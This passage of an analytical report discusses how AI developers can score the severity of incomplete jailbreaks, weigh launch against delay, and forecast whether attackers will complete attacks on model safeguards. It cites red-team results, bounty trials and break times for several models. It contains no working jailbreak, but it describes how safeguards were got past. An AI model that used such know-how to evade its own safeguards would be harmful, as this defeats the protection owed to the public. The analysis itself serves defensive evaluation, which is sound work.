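Ease of weaponization also rises sharply once the attack is complete. On launch day, someone with UK AISI's recipe would have had to restart stalled runs and join the pieces by hand, whereas the model would do this itself with the completed attack.

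How much breadth changes depends on what the assessor counts as a task. The jailbreak already worked on questions from more than one area of hacking, so it had a fair amount of breadth if answering a question counts. If only a finished operation counts, it had very little breadth at launch and might have gained a lot afterward.

Discoverability stays at zero because UK AISI is a trusted reporter and kept the technique confidential. That is reasonable when a company is deciding how urgently to respond to an incident, since a technique known only to the institute does no harm, but much less so for a launch decision, where the developer needs to know how soon somebody else will find it. UK AISI had spent only two to three days on the attack, far short of the "months of specialist work" that would also earn a zero. For launch decisions, assessors should score discoverability by the effort the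 finding took, regardless of who holds it.

The zero also makes it hard for a confidential finding's total score to reach Critical, though an assessor could still use judgement to raise the completed attack to that level.

### An attack that is still improving

The scale grades what an attack can do on the day of the assessment, and none of its axes measures how fast the attack is improving. The launch column would be the same if UK AISI had made no progress for a month. The scale therefore leaves out much of what a developer needs to know about an incomplete attack before launch, though this hardly matters for a finished jailbreak.

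The omission matters more because severity rises exponentially from one level to the next. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, High is nine times as serious as Low, and an attack now at Low with a one-in-four chance of reaching High is, on average, as serious as an attack at Medium. If each level is five times as serious, a one-in-six chance is enough. A developer that treats the finding as simply Low is in effect assuming that the attack will not progress any further.

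A jailbreak can also become more dangerous without anyone improving it, because the model it works on becomes more capable. dlscience's *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who has a working jailbreak and must decide when to use it. The jailbreak's value rises by the same amount each time AI capabilities double, so one worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. But the longer the attacker waits, the more likely the jailbreak is to stop working. On these assumptions, waiting for one doubling has the higher expected value if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of surviving that long. The growth in value is an assumption, not a measurement, but it is a good reason for developers to rescore unresolved findings before they release a stronger model.

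Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for raising a level by judgement:

- a single output is severe enough to need a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable;
- no repair is available in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability;
- the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse.

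All three can apply to incomplete attacks. The first would cover an unreliable jailbreak that worked once on something important. The second might have fitted GPT-5.6, because UK AISI kept getting past OpenAI's repairs even though OpenAI could block each specific jailbreak fairly quickly. The third would cover two partial jailbreaks that together complete a task. None of the three covers an attack that is likely to become much stronger within a week.

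The list is open-ended, so an assessor could raise the level for that reason anyway. But the draft doesn't require it, and the assessor may work for a company that has already announced a release date. To use this discretion well, the assessor would also need the attack trajectory, which the draft doesn't ask anyone to record.

Testers could fix most of this by reporting, alongside the current level, the hours spent, the date of the last real advance and the level the attack would reach if completed. UK AISI might then have reported "Low or Medium now, High if completed, two to three days of work, still advancing". Reporting only the current level would have made the launch look safer than it was.

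### Lessons from software severity scores

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS to describe severity in the same terms for nearly two decades, but Resilient Cyber argues that organisations misused it by letting the score decide what to fix first. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, but leaves out whether anyone is exploiting it and whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing them at random.

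A directive from CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which takes more account of the circumstances.

The CJS scale avoids part of the problem, because its capability gain axis measures a jailbreak against the alternatives and its discoverability axis measures whether attackers can get it. But it too has no axis for whether criminals are already using the technique. It could also be misused in the same way. If a regulator allowed launches with open findings rated up to Medium, Fable 5 would probably have passed on June 9 and might have failed a week later, though neither the model nor its safeguards had changed.

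Software security dealt with a similar gap by adding a second number. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features of the flaw and its surroundings. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same coverage of risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would estimate the probability that somebody completes the attack within 30 days of launch. That probability would be much harder to calculate, because EPSS is trained on a large record of exploited flaws and testers have published very few attack trajectories.

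Resilient Cyber also argues that a jailbreak score should reflect how the model is deployed. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is a much smaller problem than jailbreaking a model that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. This is a good criticism for businesses that build on a model. It matters less to the developer's launch decision, since a public model will reach attackers who supply their own tools, and the developer should score jailbreaks with those attackers in mind.

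### Who does the scoring

The most serious published criticism is about who controls the scale. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining the scores for their own flaws, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, maintain the scale. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 and also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author is a founding member of that project and has an interest in its success, but the concern is reasonable.

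Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale should help a little, because a developer that disagrees would have to say which axis the tester got wrong. The rule against lowering a level helps less than it seems to, because a developer that wants a lower result can score the axes lower to begin with, and a zero for capability gain is enough to decide the result.

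Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism from outside the industry. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In September, Anthropic used the scale's top level to describe what it had found on Fable 5 and 5.1, while OpenAI judged jailbreaks of Astra by its own criteria.

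AI developers may come to share a common severity scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system in November that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes, none of which measures an attack's progress. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its proposal could spread quickly if they use it. xAI, whose safeguards FAR.AI found cheap to break, is not a member.

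## Weighing launch against delay with a misuse safety case

A developer cannot decide whether to accept the risk from a jailbreak based on its severity level alone. It also needs to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn red-teamers' hours into an estimate of expected harm, which the developer compares with a limit it has already set. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as a way to set thresholds for safeguards, which most developers' frameworks lack.

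### From hours of red-teaming to expected harm

The developer first collects a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need at each stage. Skilled testers try to get the model to answer these requests in any order, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). Each tester's results form an attack trajectory, a curve that uses the number of requests answered as a consistent unit of progress and plots it against hours spent.

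Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the system instead notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts.

The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. This extension matters most when the attack is incomplete. If Lantern's testers got answers to 10 of 40 questions in 20 hours, they might need 60 more hours to get the other 30, or 600, or they might never get them.

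Next, an "uplift model" estimates how many attackers the extra work would deter. Suppose a rival with an unprotected version of Lantern's assistant would ask four questions a day and have a 50% chance of copying a show after 40 answers, or ten days. Getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 30 days, for a total of 40. If 60 of 100 such rivals would work for ten days but only five would work for 40 days, the safeguards cut the expected number of copied shows from 30 to 2.5. If one rival would have succeeded without any assistant, Lantern is responsible for the other 1.5. At $2 million a show, the expected harm is $3 million.

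The general formula for the risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *s(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. Safeguards lower *R* by making attackers take longer to reach any given chance of success. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E(r)* extra days, their chance of success at time *r/Q + E(r)* is the same as it would have been at *r/Q* without safeguards.

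Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. An attacker with an incomplete jailbreak would more likely ask the questions it unlocks and look for the rest of the answers elsewhere. Their model could then overestimate how much the safeguards slow the attacker down.

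### The claims and the one-month limit

The safety case's main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above the limit. Three claims support it:

- the assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one known route;
- the risk on that route will stay below the limit if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies;
- the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

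A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt is one that takes more than two weeks. The developer's policy is to launch only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keep red-teaming after launch, and correct a dangerous deployment within one month. After launch, the testers can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could.

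Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to use what they had obtained, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time.

This gives a developer a principled reason to launch with an incomplete attack outstanding. It only has to show that, if someone completed the attack, it could respond before the attack did too much harm. But the reasoning works only for slow threats. Clymer and colleagues say that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Hacking is often this fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network in five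 hours. Many criminal hackers are also not novices, so a safety case for Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 would have had to assume a different kind of attacker and a much shorter deadline.

### A real argument of this kind

UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards set out a similar five-step process. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute recommends letting outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence and criticise the final justification.

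Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* follows much the same steps, though it does not cite the principles. Anthropic published it in May 2025 to justify its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic expected attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks that left the model's abilities largely intact.

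In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took an average of 50 hours, and getting the eighth answer after the seventh took at least three more hours. The results show that partial success often went no further and that completing an attack still took effort. However, the classifiers Anthropic planned to launch were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat.

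Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak would help people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience plan how to obtain an infectious virus. It split 24 participants into three equal groups. Those using a jailbroken model did no better than those with only internet search, despite having an extra day, while those with an unprotected model did significantly better. The jailbreak apparently damaged the model's answers badly enough to remove most of the uplift, but Anthropic cautioned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. With eight people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

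The argument also relied on fixing jailbreaks quickly, which Anthropic said it could often do in one to ten days. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

That would be reassuring if an attacker needed help every day for months. But someone who knew what to ask could get dozens of answers in one day and use them later. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but provisionally left it out of its main analysis.

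Anthropic asked whether the safeguards put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, it did not estimate the expected harm, and it wrote that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached a critical capability level. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and researchers are exploring ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

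### A small launch decision

A developer with an incomplete attack in hand can make a simpler calculation. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that somebody completes the attack in the period at stake if the developer launches now, which it can estimate from the attack trajectory;
- *p'*, the same chance if the developer first delays for repairs;
- *q*, the chance that somebody uses a completed attack for serious harm before the developer fixes it;
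- *L*, the loss from that harm.

Delay is worthwhile when (p − p') × q × L is greater than the benefit lost by waiting.

In a hypothetical case, the attack has a 30% chance of being completed, repairs would reduce this to 10%, q is 2%, and L is $5 billion. Delay then avoids $20 million of expected harm (0.2 × 0.02 × $5 billion). If waiting costs $10 million, the developer should delay.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

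| Change | Expected harm avoided by delay | Better choice if waiting costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | Delay |
| q is 0.2% | $2 million | Launch |
| q is 20% | $200 million | Delay |
| L is $500 million | $2 million | Launch |
| L is $50 billion | $200 million | Delay |
| Repairs reduce p only to 25% | $5 million | Launch |

A tenfold overestimate of either q or L would reverse the answer. If both estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from $200,000 to $2 billion.

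In the last row, worse repairs make an earlier launch look better because the formula only compares launching now with launching later. If repairs barely help, waiting for them achieves little, but the model may still be too dangerous to release at all. Launching now carries $30 million of expected harm in this example, and the developer should withhold the model if its total benefit is smaller than that. GPT-5.6 may have been in a similar position because its repairs kept failing, so OpenAI's decision has to rest on its argument that the model would help defenders more than attackers.

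The comparison should count losses to everyone affected, so L includes the victims' losses, and the loss from delay includes harm from flaws that defenders would have fixed with the model. The loss from delay should not include all the revenue expected during those weeks, because many customers will buy later.

Delaying a launch for testing can be worthwhile even if the testing repairs nothing. Suppose a week of testing costs $5 million and would establish for certain whether the attack can be completed. There is a 30% chance that it can, in which case launching would carry $100 million of expected harm, and a further delay for repairs would cost $10 million and remove two-thirds of that harm. If the attack can't be completed, the developer launches without the repairs. Relative to launching immediately without repairs, testing first is worth $12 million on average and starting repairs immediately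 is worth $10 million. The difference is small, and a real test would be less certain, but the example shows why a developer should consider a short test before committing to a long repair.

### Reversibility and limited release

The best general argument for launching early is that a developer hosting its own model can change its mind afterwards, which lowers q in the calculation. If the chance of serious harm is proportional to how long a jailbreak keeps working, fixing it in one day instead of ten reduces q by about a factor of ten. That changes the answer in the example from delay to launch.

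This works only if the developer finds out about the jailbreak, and an attacker may keep it secret. The developer also has to treat the jailbreak as the warning, without waiting for somebody to be hurt. On biological risks, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether an attack happens before deciding what safeguards are sufficient.

Developers that publish model weights cannot make this argument. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish describes how his team reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for a couple of hundred dollars. For such a model, p is close to 1 whether or not the developer repairs its refusals, so delaying launch to repair them gains almost nothing. q also has no end date, because the developer cannot fix the weakness after release. The launch decision should depend on what the model can do without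 safeguards, which makes an incomplete attack on those safeguards almost irrelevant.

Delay is also reversible, since the developer can still launch two weeks later. It cannot recover the benefit lost in the meantime, but a limited release can save some of it. If vetted users would get 60% of the benefit, giving them early access reduces the cost of waiting in the example from $10 million to $4 million. The delay is then worthwhile if q is above 0.4%, rather than 1%. These figures exclude any harm done through the vetted users' accounts.

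Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported a release of this kind in October, in which Google gave the model first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. These users can work without the model's guardrails, so the protection depends on choosing the right people and keeping their accounts secure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends that developers add oversight for vetted researchers when they relax a model's restrictions, and that the safeguards be judged separately for each version offered.

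A limited release does little to show whether the public version's safeguards are strong enough, because users who get the model without safeguards have no reason to attack them. The developer still has to use the extra time for red-teaming.

### When the inputs are guesses

The most serious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows q or L. Past misuse offers little guidance on what people will do with a much more capable model. A baseline for comparison would help, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search.

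The problem is worst for extreme losses. If L were $5 trillion, as in a severe pandemic, the delay in the example would be worthwhile whenever q was above 1 in 100,000. No expert can reliably distinguish that probability from one in a million, yet the decision depends on the difference. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that even "one in 100,000 performance" in detecting and preventing harmful use would not be sufficient.

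Splitting the risk into parts may not improve the estimate, and a long formula can make a guess look like a measurement. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better answers if asked directly about the outcome of interest than about the steps leading to it.

Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer that launches has in effect already judged that q × L is small enough, and writing the numbers down lets others see and challenge that judgement. The developer can also choose cautious values. OpenAI was similarly cautious about capabilities when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. But Clymer and colleagues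 warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens developers needlessly.

This reply works well against the objection that the numbers are uncertain, but less well against the objection that the developer chooses them. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see a risk of this in AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because its developer found no problem at release. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout design, with testing as only one part of the argument. They also cite the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus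 on collecting evidence.

A developer can reduce the temptation by having outsiders estimate q and L before the red-teaming results arrive. It should also ask how large q would have to be to change the decision. In the example the threshold is 1%, so people who put q at 3% and people who put it at 15% should both favour delay. If some estimates are above 1% and others are below it, the calculation cannot determine whether to launch. The developer should then prefer a short delay with access for vetted users, provided that the extra testing could change those estimates or the repairs could lower p.

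## Forecasting whether an attack on an AI model will be completed

To decide whether to launch or wait, a developer needs to estimate *p*, the chance that somebody will complete the attack. The obvious method, extrapolating from attackers' progress during the test, can be unreliable, as two trials that Anthropic reported in February 2025 suggest. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts in the first trial, but four people completed the whole challenge within a week in the second.

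### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Both trials tested constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, a private bounty for which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one method of getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second trial was a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic added the results to its announcement of the research.

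| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Feedback on answers | Usually one retry per report | Immediate, from an automated grader |
| People who answered every question | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

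The system in the demonstration was probably much easier to break than the bounty's prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and so was useless as a product. Anthropic's improved classifiers for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration apparently used something close to them. Entrants in the demonstration also learned at once whether an answer counted, whereas a real attacker would have to try following it to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses they found.

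Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and then four people did so on the sixth and seventh days. The first five days were weak evidence that the safeguards were strong, because Anthropic didn't announce its prizes until the third day. It offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Of the six people who cleared the seventh level, four also cleared the eighth, so a daily count of people at the sixth and seventh levels would have given more warning than a count of finishers.

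The bounty also produced many partial results. Nine of its 113 reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count. No report got more than five when an answer needed all the detail. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Partial results are also useful to forecasters because they are the only data on an attack that nobody has finished.

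Incomplete attacks are hard to forecast from because some questions are harder than others. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. An attacker with six answers out of ten probably has the easy ones, and may be much less than 60% of the way to finishing. The safety case method that Clymer and colleagues proposed counts each answered request as one unit of progress, so a developer that uses it should check whether the remaining requests are harder than the ones already answered.

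### UK AISI's times

UK AISI has attacked the safeguards of successive models for longer than most teams, and it has published how long some of its jailbreaks took. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on the earlier model and seven hours on the later one. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

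Another rise of that size would have meant about 280 hours for a model released another six months later. The figures since then are very different. An attack on GPT-5.5 took six hours in April 2026, attacks on GPT-5.6 often succeeded within hours in July, and the attack on Fable 5 was unfinished after two to three days in June. These figures are all for cyber safeguards, and biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, so they neither refute nor extend the earlier trend. UK AISI has published no later time for biology that would extend it.

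Each time also comes from a single attempt. Suppose the testers have a constant chance of success per hour. If the two models were equally strong, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only about one in 41 such comparisons. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but the 95% range for the difference runs from barely harder to about 1,600 times harder.

The two times also measured different work, since only the seven hours were spent inventing a new attack. Davies said his team of testers comes up with more sophisticated methods every time defenders make progress. If the times stayed the same from one model to the next, it could therefore mean that testers and defenders had improved equally.

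The choice of models matters just as much. Davies also reported that the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Someone who tested a weak model and then a strong one could see rapid improvement even if both tests took place in the same month. UK AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which models and kinds of misuse are compared, and that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

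The institute broke every model it tested up to December 2025, and that record supports a cruder prediction much better. A developer should assume that *p* is close to 1 for a skilled team with good access and no deadline, and try to estimate how long the team would need.

### How much a clean record rules out

Surgeons face a similar problem with complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for them. If a complication has not happened in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

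The same rule applies to hours of red-teaming. If attackers succeed at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they have no success in *n* hours is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so if the rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would be less than about 5%. After 1,000 hours without a success, the rate could still be as high as 0.003 per hour, which would mean an average of 30 successes in the next 10,000 hours. A popular model could face 10,000 hours of attacks in a single week if 250 people each spent 40 hours on it.

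Participants in Anthropic's bounty spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By this rule, that result is compatible with up to 2.4 universal jailbreaks in the 3,700 hours people spent on the demonstration, where they found one, or two counting the borderline case. So even if Anthropic had used the same system both times, the second result would not have contradicted the first. The limit of 2.4 is uncertain, because Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and calibrated them with participants' own reports, which may have inflated the total.

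Anthropic has since published better data in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which gives results for four systems that red-teamers attacked in bounties under similar rules. The paper counts a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
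| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per attempt, about a quarter of the previous generation's. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is probably real but could still be luck. Similarly, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on this version is compatible with a true rate of about one every 580 hours.

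Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty soon did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This does not contradict the rule of three, because its limit applies only to more hours of the same kind of testing, and experts with automated tools test differently.

When engineers test safety equipment, the mix of tests can differ from the mix of demands in actual use. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* provides a way to recalculate the bound when this happens. To apply this method to jailbreaks, a developer would need to know how often real attackers make each kind of attempt, which it can only guess.

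### Weaknesses that nobody has found yet

Testers usually find several weaknesses, and after the developer repairs them, it is unclear how many remain. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit for ordinary software faults that also applies to this case.

Suppose that a system starts with *N* weaknesses and that testers discover each one at its own constant rate, *r*. The chance that a weakness is still undiscovered after *t* hours is e^(−rt). Its expected contribution to the rate of new discoveries at that point is therefore:

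r × e^(−rt)

This is small for a weakness that is very easy to find, because testers have almost certainly found it already. It is also small for one that is very hard to find. To get the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to *r*, which gives (1 − rt) × e^(−rt). This equals zero when r = 1/t, so no single weakness can contribute more than 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. Adding up all *N* weaknesses gives the limit:

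expected rate of new discoveries ≤ N / (e × t)

With 10 weaknesses and 1,000 hours of testing, the limit is 10/2,718, or 0.0037 new discoveries per hour, which is one every 272 hours. On the same assumptions, people would find, on average, at most about seven of the ten in the next 10,000 hours.

The formula is useful because the developer can apply it without knowing how hard any of the weaknesses is to find. It also gives the amount of further testing needed to lower the limit. Halving the limit takes twice as many hours, and reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many.

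The developer has to estimate *N*, which is hard. UK AISI reported that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. If a system starts with 100 weaknesses instead of 10, the limit after 1,000 hours is one discovery every 27 hours.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked their limit against real failure records. In a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, the time to the next failure was mostly longer than the limit required. The one failure that came far too early was due to a bad repair. In telephone switches, reliability dropped below expectations after long use, apparently because customers at new sites used the equipment differently. Over the long run the limit held fairly well, and for most realistic software they expected it to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten.

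Attackers are harder to predict than telephone customers, and they break all three of the assumptions behind the formula:

- *Each weakness has a constant discovery rate.* Customers stumble on faults, but attackers look for them and share hints. A weakness that one person in a thousand would have found can become easy overnight, when somebody publishes a related idea.
- *The developer repairs each weakness as soon as somebody finds it.* A criminal will keep a jailbreak secret for as long as possible. If a weakness has to cause *d* failures before the developer removes it, the limit is *d* times higher. With three failures each, the example becomes one every 91 hours.
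- *A repair does not affect the other weaknesses.* A classifier that developers retrain to block one attack may become worse at blocking another. It may also learn only the wording of the attack, as may have happened with GPT-5.6.

*N* may be effectively infinite. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many faults, each infinitely small, and conclude that testing and repair would then leave the failure rate unchanged. Language models may be close to this case, since people can phrase a request in an almost unlimited number of ways. One sign of this in a developer's records would be testers still finding new jailbreaks as quickly in the fourth week as in the first, despite repairs each week. The developer should not rely on the formula if that happens.

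### Learning from attempts that failed

Both calculations record only whether an attempt succeeded, but a failed attempt can provide more information. A prompt that a model usually refuses will sometimes work if an attacker repeats it enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt in a large collection was to work, based on a small sample in which no prompt had yet worked reliably.

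The researchers first measured each sampled prompt's probability of producing the harmful output. They converted the ten highest probabilities to scores using the formula −log(−log(probability)). They then plotted each score against the fraction of sampled prompts that scored at least as high, with the fraction on a logarithmic scale. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the size of rare floods, predicts that the points will often fall near a straight line. If the line fits the worst prompts in 100 and in 1,000 well, a forecaster can extend it to the worst in 100,000.

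Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give the developer false confidence. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

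These forecasts are good for such a difficult problem, but some were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size would have made no practical difference. But a developer relying on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the bad ones.

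A smaller experiment more closely resembled a launch decision. Jones and colleagues collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and focused on substances for which no prompt in a small sample produced apparently useful instructions more than half the time. They then forecast whether any prompt in a larger set would, and were right 75% of the time.

All of these forecasts are about larger numbers of the same kind of attempt. The larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, the same program generated the prompts in both, and the simulated attackers never changed their approach in response to a refusal. Jones and colleagues left the effect of new kinds of prompts to later research.

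Newer evidence suggests that results can depend heavily on the kind of attacker. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that, for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a low-effort attacker using the same toolkit. In a November case study of the monitors developers use to watch AI systems, UK AISI found that the choice of attack policy can make an evaluation misleading. Both results are reasons to distrust a forecast based on only one kind of attacker, though neither gives developers a way to forecast what a different kind will manage.

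### Waiting for a new idea

Researchers had already noticed the same division in computer security. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposed, based on experiments in which people broke into computer systems, that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then work through the standard methods, and finally have to innovate. Jonsson and Olovsson expected successes to be common only in the middle phase. In that phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the success rate were constant.

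This gives the constant-rate formulas some support while attackers are still working through methods they already have, but none once they need a new idea. An incomplete attack that has stalled may well have reached that phase, and it could stay stalled for years or start progressing again tomorrow.

The missing piece of an attack may also come from something the trajectory does not cover. One report in Anthropic's bounty seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. It turned out that the classifiers had worked, but a mistake in how Anthropic had installed them let a little text through after they flagged an answer. A forecaster who studied only how many questions people were answering per hour would have had no reason to expect this.

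A developer should therefore ask its testers what is stopping them. If Lantern's testers have a method that works on ten of the twelve steps, and they expect it to work on the last two with enough retries, their progress so far is a reasonable basis for a forecast. But if the assistant always loses track of the show after the tenth step and nobody knows how to prevent it, someone has to estimate how likely a solution is, and the hours already spent are only a rough guide.

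If both routes are open, Lantern can estimate them separately. Suppose the trajectory implies a 15% chance that somebody will complete the attack with the existing method in the next four weeks. Lantern's experts guess that someone would think of a better method about once every 20 weeks, which gives an 18% chance over the same four weeks. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.85 × 0.82), or about 30%. Over 20 weeks, the chance of a better method alone rises to 63%. The combined estimate depends more on the experts' guess as the period gets longer, and whoever makes the launch decision couldn't see this from a single figure for *p*.

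Few people have tested forecasts of whether a partial jailbreak will be completed. Cryptographers have a much longer record of such forecasts, having watched partial attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 for years before anyone completed them.

### When programs do the searching

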